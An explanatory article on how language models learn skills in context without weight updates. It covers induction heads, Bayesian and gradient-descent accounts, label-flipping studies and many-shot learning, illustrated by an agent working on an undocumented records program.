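# Learning new skills in context: how language models acquire abilities without weight updates

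## What counts as learning a skill in context

In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from material in a language model's input, while the model stays unchanged. For example, a model given twenty English sentences with their French translations, followed by one English sentence alone, continues the pattern by supplying the French. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) studied this effect in OpenAI's GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 examples of a task. Models can now take in whole manuals or records of many hours of work, and researchers still disagree about how much of the resulting improvement counts as learning.

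The question matters most for long jobs in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a company asks an AI system to move ten years of customer records into an in-house program. The engineer who wrote it has left, the program has no manual, and the job will take several days.

### Weights, context and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of those connections and determine how the model turns input into output. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This process builds an answer to a question, or a command for the records program, one token at a time.

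Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretraining text doesn't include the engineer's program, but it includes many similar ones. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, often with examples of one kind of work. In 2020 it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A developer with enough recorded sessions, or with a test copy of the records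 program for the model to practise on, could use either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train a model for this job, but the company in the example has only a finished model.

A finished model's weights do not change in ordinary use, so sessions differ in what the context window holds. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can read at once when producing its next output. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Windows have since grown from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to 1 million, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

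An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The software, often called scaffolding, sends the model the contents of the window, and the model outputs a command. The software runs the command, adds the printed result to the window, and sends the longer text back to the model for the next command. By the first afternoon, the window holds a log of everything the agent has tried on the records program and what happened. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) attributes the quality of each response mainly to what the model can see at that moment: its instructions, the saved history, and any notes from earlier work. This loop never changes the weights, so if the agent handles the program better on Wednesday than it did on Monday, the improvement comes from the text the model is given.

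### Retrieval, reminding and acquisition

That improvement can have different causes. One is retrieval, in which the model finds a fact in its context and uses it. For example, on Monday the program prints "error 417", and a message further down explains that another user has locked the table. When the same error appears on Tuesday, the agent waits for the lock to clear instead of retrying.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, describe a range that runs from simple memory of this sort to learning complex new tasks. A task falls on the range if the best possible predictor with access to earlier observations does better than the best one that sees only the current observation and its position in the sequence, so even choosing a plural verb to match a plural subject counts. They acknowledge that such a wide definition may seem to make the term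 meaningless, and it is too wide for deciding whether an agent has gained a skill.

The program's search function shows a different cause. The agent first guesses the wrong format for a search, then finds two old searches in a log file, written in SQL, a standard language for querying databases. From then on it writes long, intricate searches that no example contained. The model had learned SQL in pretraining, and the examples only indicated which of its skills to use.

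Brown and colleagues saw that their results did not settle whether GPT-3 had learned tasks from scratch while reading the prompt or had recognised tasks from its training. They expected the answer to differ from task to task. They reasoned that translation must come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word looked more like learning something new.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two effects by tampering with labels. They gave three model families of the time, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, short texts to classify, such as film reviews to mark as positive or negative, from 16 datasets. In one condition they assigned the labels in the examples at random. The models still beat chance, and even models with 350 million weights did so after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples raised the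 score much. The examples had revealed what the task was, and the model's prior, meaning what it would do or believe from training alone, supplied the answers. Pan and colleagues express pure reminding as an equation:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The probability of answer y for a new input x depends on which inputs and labels appear in the examples, but not on how they are paired.

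In another condition, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and changed the assignment for each prompt, so that models could not get the answer from their priors. Small models gained little from extra examples, but large models improved steadily, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched the scores they got with the true labels. The scores are now dated, but the method still distinguishes a model that uses the pairings of inputs and labels from one that only recognises the task.

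Later studies have found evidence for both memorisation and a more general ability. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples in a prompt bring memorised training data to the surface, most effectively when the examples have no labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised material. This correlation cannot show that memorisation fully explains in-context learning, and *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it does not. The paper tested Pythia, a family of open models, on patterns of randomly chosen tokens that the training text is very unlikely to contain. The models could still detect and continue the patterns, but they were less accurate when the patterns used rarer tokens. A fully general copying procedure would work equally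 well with common and rare tokens, so the ability goes beyond memorisation but still depends on the statistics of the training data.

Acquisition, the remaining possibility, means that the model becomes able to do something it could not do before it read the material. The records program calls for acquisition because it queues all changes until the user types "seal", then carries them out in reverse order of entry. To create a customer account and then attach an invoice to it, the user must enter the invoice first. Pretraining would lead a model to expect the opposite, since most software carries out commands in the order it receives them. An agent that works out the rule from the log, and can then plan a batch of forty interdependent changes backwards, has gained a new ability.

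The model already knew how to reverse a list, and such prior knowledge blurs the line between reminding and acquisition. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping a new pattern onto old concepts could count as an advanced form of recognising a task. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a workable way to draw the line: the knowledge must be new, but the model may apply it with reasoning it already has. People learn in much the same way, as when a bookkeeper who can already add learns a new accounting program. A useful test is whether the model could do the whole task before it read the material.

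### Four checks for acquisition

Four checks together separate acquisition from its lookalikes:

1. The model fails at the task without the material.
2. It succeeds with the material.
3. It succeeds on new cases that are not in the material.
4. It fails again when someone removes or falsifies the informative part and leaves the rest in place.

To test the agent without the material, the company opens a fresh session with the same model and an empty log, and gives the agent a batch of changes that depend on one another. Only the first attempt counts, because an agent that can keep trying may learn the rule from its own failures during the test. The batch should also be long enough that the agent is unlikely to succeed by luck. A random guess at the order is right half the time with two changes, but only once in 120 with five changes that must run in a single fixed order.

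The same check helps detect tasks in published tests that a model has already seen in training. For this reason, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts and reran part of CL-bench, their 2026 test of whether models can use new knowledge supplied in the context. The test's writers made the material new by inventing it, altering real facts and documents, or choosing subjects so specialised or recent that training data hardly cover them. An undocumented in-house program is also new in this sense, but less so if its designer copied the conventions of a well-known product.

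If a model succeeds with the log in its context, that shows only that the text helps. The model could be repeating a batch that the log already contains. Testing it on new cases rules this out. These can be similar to the log's contents, such as a slightly different batch of customer records, or less similar, such as a batch that mixes invoices, refunds and address changes, with dependencies across all of them. Lampinen and colleagues call for tests on less similar cases, such as whether a model that has learned a function on whole numbers can apply it to fractions.

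The distance matters because in-context learning can be shallow. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a large set of experiments that controlled for memorisation, pretraining, prompt wording and shifts between the examples and the test cases. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds that models rely on regularities in the prompt and that their accuracy varies between formally similar tasks. An agent that had only noticed that invoices come before accounts in the log would pass a test on a nearby batch but fail one on a mixed batch.

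For the last check, the company could delete the results of the sealed batches from the log and keep the commands, so that the length and layout hardly change. A stronger version would falsify the results so that the program appears to carry out changes in the order they were entered. An agent that relies on the log will then enter its changes in the wrong order, and the company can predict which mistakes it will make. A predicted mistake is better evidence than a drop in performance, because damaged text can confuse a model for unrelated reasons. Niu and colleagues used a similar design. They told a model to suppose that Canada and Germany had swapped capitals, stated that Canada's capital was now Berlin, and checked whether the model would name Ottawa as Germany's capital. Ottawa does not appear in the prompt, and the answer contradicts what the model learned in training.

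The three episodes with the records program come apart under these checks:

| What the agent does | Fails without the material | Succeeds with it | Succeeds on new cases | Fails when the key part is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits after error 417 (retrieval) | Yes | Yes | No: the log says nothing about error 422 | Yes |
| Writes searches in SQL (reminding) | Yes, until it knows the language | Yes | Yes | No: it still writes correct SQL if the example searches appear with the wrong results |
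| Orders changes for sealing (acquisition) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checks concern behaviour alone, and leave open how a network with fixed weights manages any of this.

### Examples, rules and rewarded attempts

The informative material comes in three main kinds, and the company might have any of them. The first is worked examples, such as a file of several hundred old batches and their results that the engineer may have left. Learning from hundreds or thousands of examples is called many-shot learning. The second is written rules. A colleague may remember how the program behaves and write a page of them, including the one about reverse order. The third is the agent's own attempts, which it can use if it has neither examples nor rules. The ordered record of everything the agent saw and did in one attempt is called a trajectory. If each trajectory ends with a reward, such as a count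 of the records that arrived intact, the agent can compare good attempts with bad ones and change its approach. Improving this way with fixed weights is called in-context reinforcement learning.

Written rules, examples and rewarded attempts differ in how much they leave the model to work out. A written rule states the reverse order, so the model only has to apply it. When the model is given examples, it must infer the rule. When it learns from rewarded attempts, it must also produce the evidence by trying something other than the response its prior makes most likely. Lampinen and colleagues note that a task description sometimes works nearly as well as a few examples, and that giving both often works better still.

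### Two limits that training does not share

A long enough job will not fit in the context window. Suppose each command to the records program, with the model's reasoning and the printed result, takes 2,000 tokens. A window of 1 million tokens then holds 500 commands. At one command a minute, it fills in a little over eight hours, before the second day begins. Some entries must then be removed to make room, and the batch that revealed the reverse order may be among the oldest.

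The contents of the window also vanish when the session ends, unless someone saves them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to long-term memory loss. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a simple way to save skills drawn from a context, which is to put them in a short text file that is added to a later prompt, with no change to the weights. The agent could write "changes run in reverse order of entry" in such a file on Monday and read it on Tuesday. But the file can only help with what the agent wrote down, and it takes up part of the window each time, whereas a skill trained into the weights is available in every session without using any of the window.

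Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Dou and colleagues see context as an attractive alternative to fine-tuning because it can specialise a model immediately, without the computation that fine-tuning requires or the risk that new training erases old abilities. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that context alone will not be enough. They point out that long contexts take a lot of computation, that performance declines as contexts grow, and that a model with frozen weights cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its surroundings. They would add a lasting memory outside the model and occasionally update the weights from it. For the company, the question is whether, by the last day of the job, an agent with only its context and saved notes can handle the records program as well as a model whose developers had trained it on that program beforehand.

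## How a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

A language model with fixed weights computes a function f(C, x), where x is the current input and C is the text before it. Each context C therefore gives a different function of x. For example, an agent with the log of sealed batches in its context applies a different function to the next batch than it would with an empty log.

A language model uses its context through an operation called attention. Researchers know exactly how attention works, but they disagree about what trained models compute with it. Some propose that models copy earlier patterns, others that they infer which of the tasks seen in training the text belongs to, and others that they run a form of training within a single pass over the text.

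### Attention

GPT-3 and nearly all language models since are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer revises these vectors. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "seal" carries little more than the identity of the word. Higher up, it can also carry information about what happened after earlier uses of "seal". Attention brings that information in, as follows:

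1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of trained weights. This gives the token a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors.
2. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means a good match.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become shares of about 79%, 11% and 11%.
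4. The layer adds up the values in proportion to their shares, multiplies the sum by one more matrix of weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

In symbols, with query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the sum in step 4 is

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The matrices stay fixed during use, but the model computes the shares aᵢ from the text. Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The token's vector then passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

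### Induction heads

Suppose the records program has a table named "vexlor", which the model reads as two tokens, "vex" and "lor". When the name first appears in the log, a head in a lower layer adds to the vector for "lor" the information that the previous token was "vex". When "vex" appears again, a head in a higher layer produces a query that matches this information. The higher head then attends mostly to the earlier "lor" and raises the probability that "lor" comes next. This head, called an induction head, completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are, so it works on names that were not in the training text.

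Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in the same stretch of training. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an advantage of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability on average. One-layer models, which cannot feed one attention head's output into another, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the design so that a token's key could include part of the previous token's key, even a one-layer model improved.

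They also removed induction heads from small models that had attention but no MLPs, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such tests for large models, where their evidence was mainly that the two changes happened together. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched looser patterns. They tested one head on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination.

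Later experiments suggested that induction heads contribute less to learning from a few examples than previously thought. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified heads whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as turning singular nouns into plurals. Adding this output, called a function vector, to the model's calculation can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled up to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

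Some heads score highly as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling heads in the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function vector heads reduced it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the advantage at the 500th token, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. The earlier and later studies had therefore measured different abilities under the same name. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but that the reverse never happens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference between the two types of head in three further models, two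 of which had unusual designs that add layers during training or run layers repeatedly.

Models still need copying when a sequence is new. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

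But the ability depends on more than a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's copying, while the wider group of heads around them accounted for nearly all of it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reported that, in the smallest Pythia model, removing the MLP beside the strongest induction head reduced copying even more than removing the head. An agent on the records program probably needs both induction heads to repeat "vexlor" correctly and something closer to a function vector to order a batch it has not seen.

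### Bayesian inference over tasks

Another account traces this ability to the training text. Documents have a consistent subject and form, so a model must infer what kind of document it is processing to predict the text well. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, much as it does with an ordinary document.

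If D is the set of examples, x the new input and y a possible answer, the account takes this form:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_task p(y | x, task) p(task | D)

The model averages the predictions each task would give for x, weighting each prediction by the task's probability given the examples D. By Bayes' rule, this probability, p(task | D), is proportional to p(D | task) p(task), where p(task) is the prior from training.

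The records program gives a simple case with two possible tasks, "changes run in order of entry" and "changes run in reverse order". Suppose training leaves the model with a prior of 99% for the usual order and 1% for the reverse, and each sealed batch in the log is 20 times as probable under the reverse rule. The probability of the reverse rule then rises to 17% after one batch, 80% after two and 99% after three, without any change to the weights.

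By the same arithmetic, a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero however long the log is. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training distribution, so their theory seems to describe how a model recalls a concept rather than how it acquires a new one. This limit is less serious if the set of tasks is large. If the model gives even a small probability to every combination of familiar operations, it can arrive at "run the queue, but reversed" although no training document described such a program.

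Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each one. A prompt that lists examples doesn't look like such a document, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples are added, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than these unnatural jumps obscure.

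They then built a small artificial dataset with this structure and trained networks on it. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context, which suggests that the structure of the training data can produce the ability without a transformer. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger models did better in context than smaller ones that had fitted the training data equally well, which the theory does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models and uses it to describe activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors.

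### Gradient descent inside attention

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how the error would change with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can make the same prediction as a model trained for one such step, even though the layer's own weights stay fixed.

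Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model with a single weight, y = wx. The error is half the sum of the squared differences:

L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

The gradient of the loss is (w − 2)·1 + (2w − 4)·2, which equals −10 at the starting point w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives w = 0 + 0.1·10 = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The correct rule, y = 2x, gives 6, so one step covers half the distance. A second step would raise the prediction to 4.5.

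Linear attention, which leaves out softmax, reaches the same answer without computing w. The query is the new input, 3. The keys are the example inputs, 1 and 2, and the values are the example outputs, 2 and 4. The scores are 3·1 = 3 and 3·2 = 6, and the output, with the factor 0.1 built into the layer's weights, is

0.1(2·3 + 4·6) = 3

The results agree because both methods compute one sum with the brackets in different places:

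0.1 Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx) = (0.1 Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)x

On the left, attention compares the new input with each example, while on the right, training first combines the examples into a weight and then applies it. Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.

They also trained single layers of linear attention on thousands of small regression problems, each with a new rule and ten examples. The trained layers performed as well as one step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the theoretical construction. Networks with several layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent, with a learned correction that made them faster than the plain version. The researchers expected these findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

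Matching answers are weak evidence of a shared method. A Bayesian whose prior for w is centered on 0, with a variance one fifth of the noise variance, would also estimate w = 10/(5 + 5) = 1 from the two examples and predict 3. More data can distinguish the two methods. If each pair appears three times, one gradient step with the same step size overshoots to w = 3, while the Bayesian estimate rises only to 1.5.

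Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) explain in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* why the equivalence does not carry over to large trained models. The construction shows that some transformer weights can imitate gradient descent on some task, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression examples in a fixed format, whereas language models train on text of every kind. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also sets one matrix according to the number of examples in the prompt, but a model's weights are fixed before that number is known.

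The order of examples poses a further problem for the hypothesis that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's answers varied when Shen and colleagues put eight news articles in ten different orders. This argument rules out only methods that ignore order, so they also compared in-context learning directly with fine-tuning by gradient descent, across several datasets and numbers of examples. The two changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis for real language models.

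### Context as a temporary weight change

More recent work makes an exact statement about real models, though a weaker one. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare a layer's calculation with and without the context. Let a be the output of attention for the current token when the context is missing, a_C the output when it is present, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Then

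W a_C = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The context therefore has the same effect on the MLP as a change ΔW to its weights. As an example with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, suppose the weight W is 5, and the input is a = 2 without the context and a_C = 3 with it. With the context, the result is 5·3 = 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 would give the same result, 7.5·2 = 15, so ΔW = 2.5. In a full-sized layer, ΔW has rank one, so it changes the effect of W along only one direction of the input.

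The change depends on the current token as well as the context. If another token has a = 4 and a_C = 5, the result with the context is 25, and the weight must rise by only 1.25 to match it. So no single new value of W can exactly replace the context for both tokens.

Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network. The identity alone is therefore not evidence of learning. They also show that the sequence of changes, as tokens arrive one by one, can be written as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of additions. Their experiments provide more specific evidence. In transformers they had trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions.

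Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to other token positions and layers, but left models trained on language to later work. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, then adapted it to the designs of current language models and tested it on two sets of open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, they asked Gemma to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and patched the weights instead. At high numerical precision, the patched model chose the same token as the original at every step. At the lower precision common in practice, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the method raised this to 100%.

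The patch had to absorb both the prompt and the answer so far, and the researchers recomputed it for every token. Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer actually runs such a learning algorithm. The equivalence also doesn't turn a log into permanent knowledge of the records program. Dherin and colleagues did combine the changes for up to 100 inputs into one fixed patch, which came close to reproducing the context's effect on new inputs. However, they tested this only on regression problems in a one-layer transformer.

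### Recognising a task or learning it

The three accounts don't settle how much a given model relies on the examples and how much on its prior. Researchers have tested this by changing the labels, as Pan and colleagues did. The dispute began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models with up to 175 billion weights. The researchers gave the models 16 examples from each of 26 datasets, on tasks such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

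Random labels are sometimes correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four comparisons, the examples still provided at least 92% of their usual benefit. In the fourth, the open model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. The examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

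In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) explain this benefit as a correction to the model's prior over outputs, and even a context with no information about the answer can supply that correction. Similarly, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that false rewards barely changed how much models improved over repeated attempts.

A harder test is to reverse every label, so that the examples contradict the prior. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, marked positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, and did the same with other two-way classification tasks. They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant a model was following the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model from 2022, fell from 90.3% with correct labels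 to 22.5% with reversed ones. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than the level of guessing.

The two sets of results are compatible. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, and Wei and colleagues found that it could not follow reversed labels. The Bayesian formula also predicts a difference between random and reversed labels. In a two-way task, random labels match the usual rule about half the time and the reversed rule the rest of the time, so they favour neither rule and the model's answer depends on its prior. Reversed labels all favour the reversed rule, so each example adds to the evidence for it.

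Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models did much better than small ones, as Pan and colleagues also found with arbitrary symbols. Learning a new pairing is a separate ability from overriding an old one, because instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning what "foo" and "bar" meant but worse at following reversed labels. In the reversed-label test, accuracy was measured against the original labels, so a score below the level of guessing meant that a model was following the reversed ones. The original PaLM models scored as low as 31%, whereas the tuned versions never fell below the level of guessing.

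Small models still have trouble with the second of these abilities. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they cannot flip their labels, based on tests that swapped positive and negative sentiment and rotated the labels in a task with three possible answers. The reverse order in the records program poses a similar problem. A small model could read many sealed batches and still enter the account before the invoice, even if it could easily learn an arbitrary code for each type of record.

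## Learning from hundreds or thousands of examples

Many-shot learning became practical only when context windows grew. A window the size of GPT-3's usually held no more than about 32 examples. In *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) built small models with a more efficient form of attention and gave them up to 2,000 examples. On average, the models did best with about 12,000 tokens, although they could process up to 256,000.

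The engineer's file of old batches could supply a prompt of this kind for the records program. The company would have to work out how many batches to include, which ones, and whether their order matters.

### Building and testing a many-shot prompt

The examples in a many-shot prompt all share one format. In Banking-77, a widely used test, each example is a bank customer's message followed by one of 77 labels, such as "lost or stolen card". The prompt lists the examples and ends with a new message for the model to label. Each example takes about 27 tokens, so nearly 3,000 fit in 80,000 tokens. A geometry problem with its worked solution can be about 30 times as long, according to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so a long context window holds a few hundred at most.

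The simplest way to choose examples is to draw them at random and use the same set for every question. The software can then process the examples once and reuse the key-value cache. The alternative is retrieval, where a search program picks the examples most similar to each question. One common search formula, BM25, compares the words in the question and each example, giving rare words more weight. Because retrieval changes the prompt for each question, the model must process the examples again every time. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) describes compromises that still allow caching and consistently beat random selection on Google's Gemini models.

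To draw a learning curve, researchers ask the same test questions with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples in the prompt and plot accuracy against the number of examples. They repeat each measurement with different random selections or orders of examples, because a lucky selection or order can look like a gain from adding more examples.

### Gains past 2,000 examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) applied this procedure to five classification datasets, with 6 to 151 labels each, and one dialogue summarisation dataset. Most of their tests used models with about 7 billion weights, including versions of Llama 2 with windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They asked 250 questions per dataset and averaged the results over ten random shuffles of the examples. For classification, they allowed only valid labels as answers.

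In the Llama 2 version with the longest context window, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised classification accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and by as much as 50.8 points. On many of the datasets with a large number of labels, accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples. These datasets leave more to learn, since when a dataset has 151 labels, ten examples can illustrate at most ten of them.

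Careful selection of examples mattered less as their number grew. On Banking-77, choosing examples with BM25 retrieval beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same datasets, either by changing all its weights or with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. With few examples, in-context learning usually beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than the context window could hold. Full fine-tuning on far more examples gave the highest accuracy on most datasets. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, neither fine-tuning method beat in-context learning at the same number of examples. Where accuracy is similar, fine-tuning still has the practical advantage that the model does not have to attend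 to thousands of examples for every question.

The order of the examples mattered less in long prompts, except when examples with the same label were grouped together. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10, but grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. If the engineer's file lists all the invoices before the refunds, the company should shuffle it.

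### Reading only nearby examples

Grouping examples by label hurts performance, which suggests that an example is more useful when it appears near examples with other labels. An example's keys and values depend on the earlier text that its tokens attend to, and in a long run of identical labels, that text contains no examples with other labels for contrast.

Bertsch and colleagues tested how far back each example must attend. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the previous two and the first one in the prompt. The test question could still attend to every example. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples preserved 95% of the accuracy of normal attention, although each example could attend to at most 199 others. Blocks of fewer than ten gave accuracy near zero. Once blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply, even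 though each example still attended to at most four blocks.

Extra examples could help in two ways. The model could use earlier examples to refine how it represents later ones, and so distinguish the labels more precisely. Or a larger set could be more likely to contain a message similar to the new one. The block design cuts most of the long connections between examples that the first explanation requires, but the model can still search for a similar message. Since accuracy hardly fell, Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from finding relevant examples. Their retrieval results are consistent with this, because a few well-chosen examples came close to the accuracy of a very long prompt of random ones.

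Under this design, the model could still combine many examples when it reaches the question. Von Oswald and colleagues' linear attention layer does this even though its examples never attend to one another. A better way to tell searching from combining is to remove particular examples and see which removals hurt the model's performance.

### Similar examples or the whole set

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, ran this test. For each question they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to it or the 10% least similar, and compared the scores:

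ratio = score without the least similar examples / score without the most similar examples

Zou and colleagues divided a model's score without the least similar examples by its score without the most similar ones. Scores of 80 and 60, for example, give a ratio of 1.33, which suggests that the model depends on close matches. The ratio, averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, was high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most of the symbolic puzzles. In two classification tasks, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with only the most similar 10% of examples as with all of them.

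They then built a benchmark with five tasks of the first kind, which they call similar-sample learning, and eleven of the second, which they call all-sample learning. They tested twelve models on both, with these results for four of them:

| Model | Kind of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
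| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Similar-sample | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| | All-sample | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

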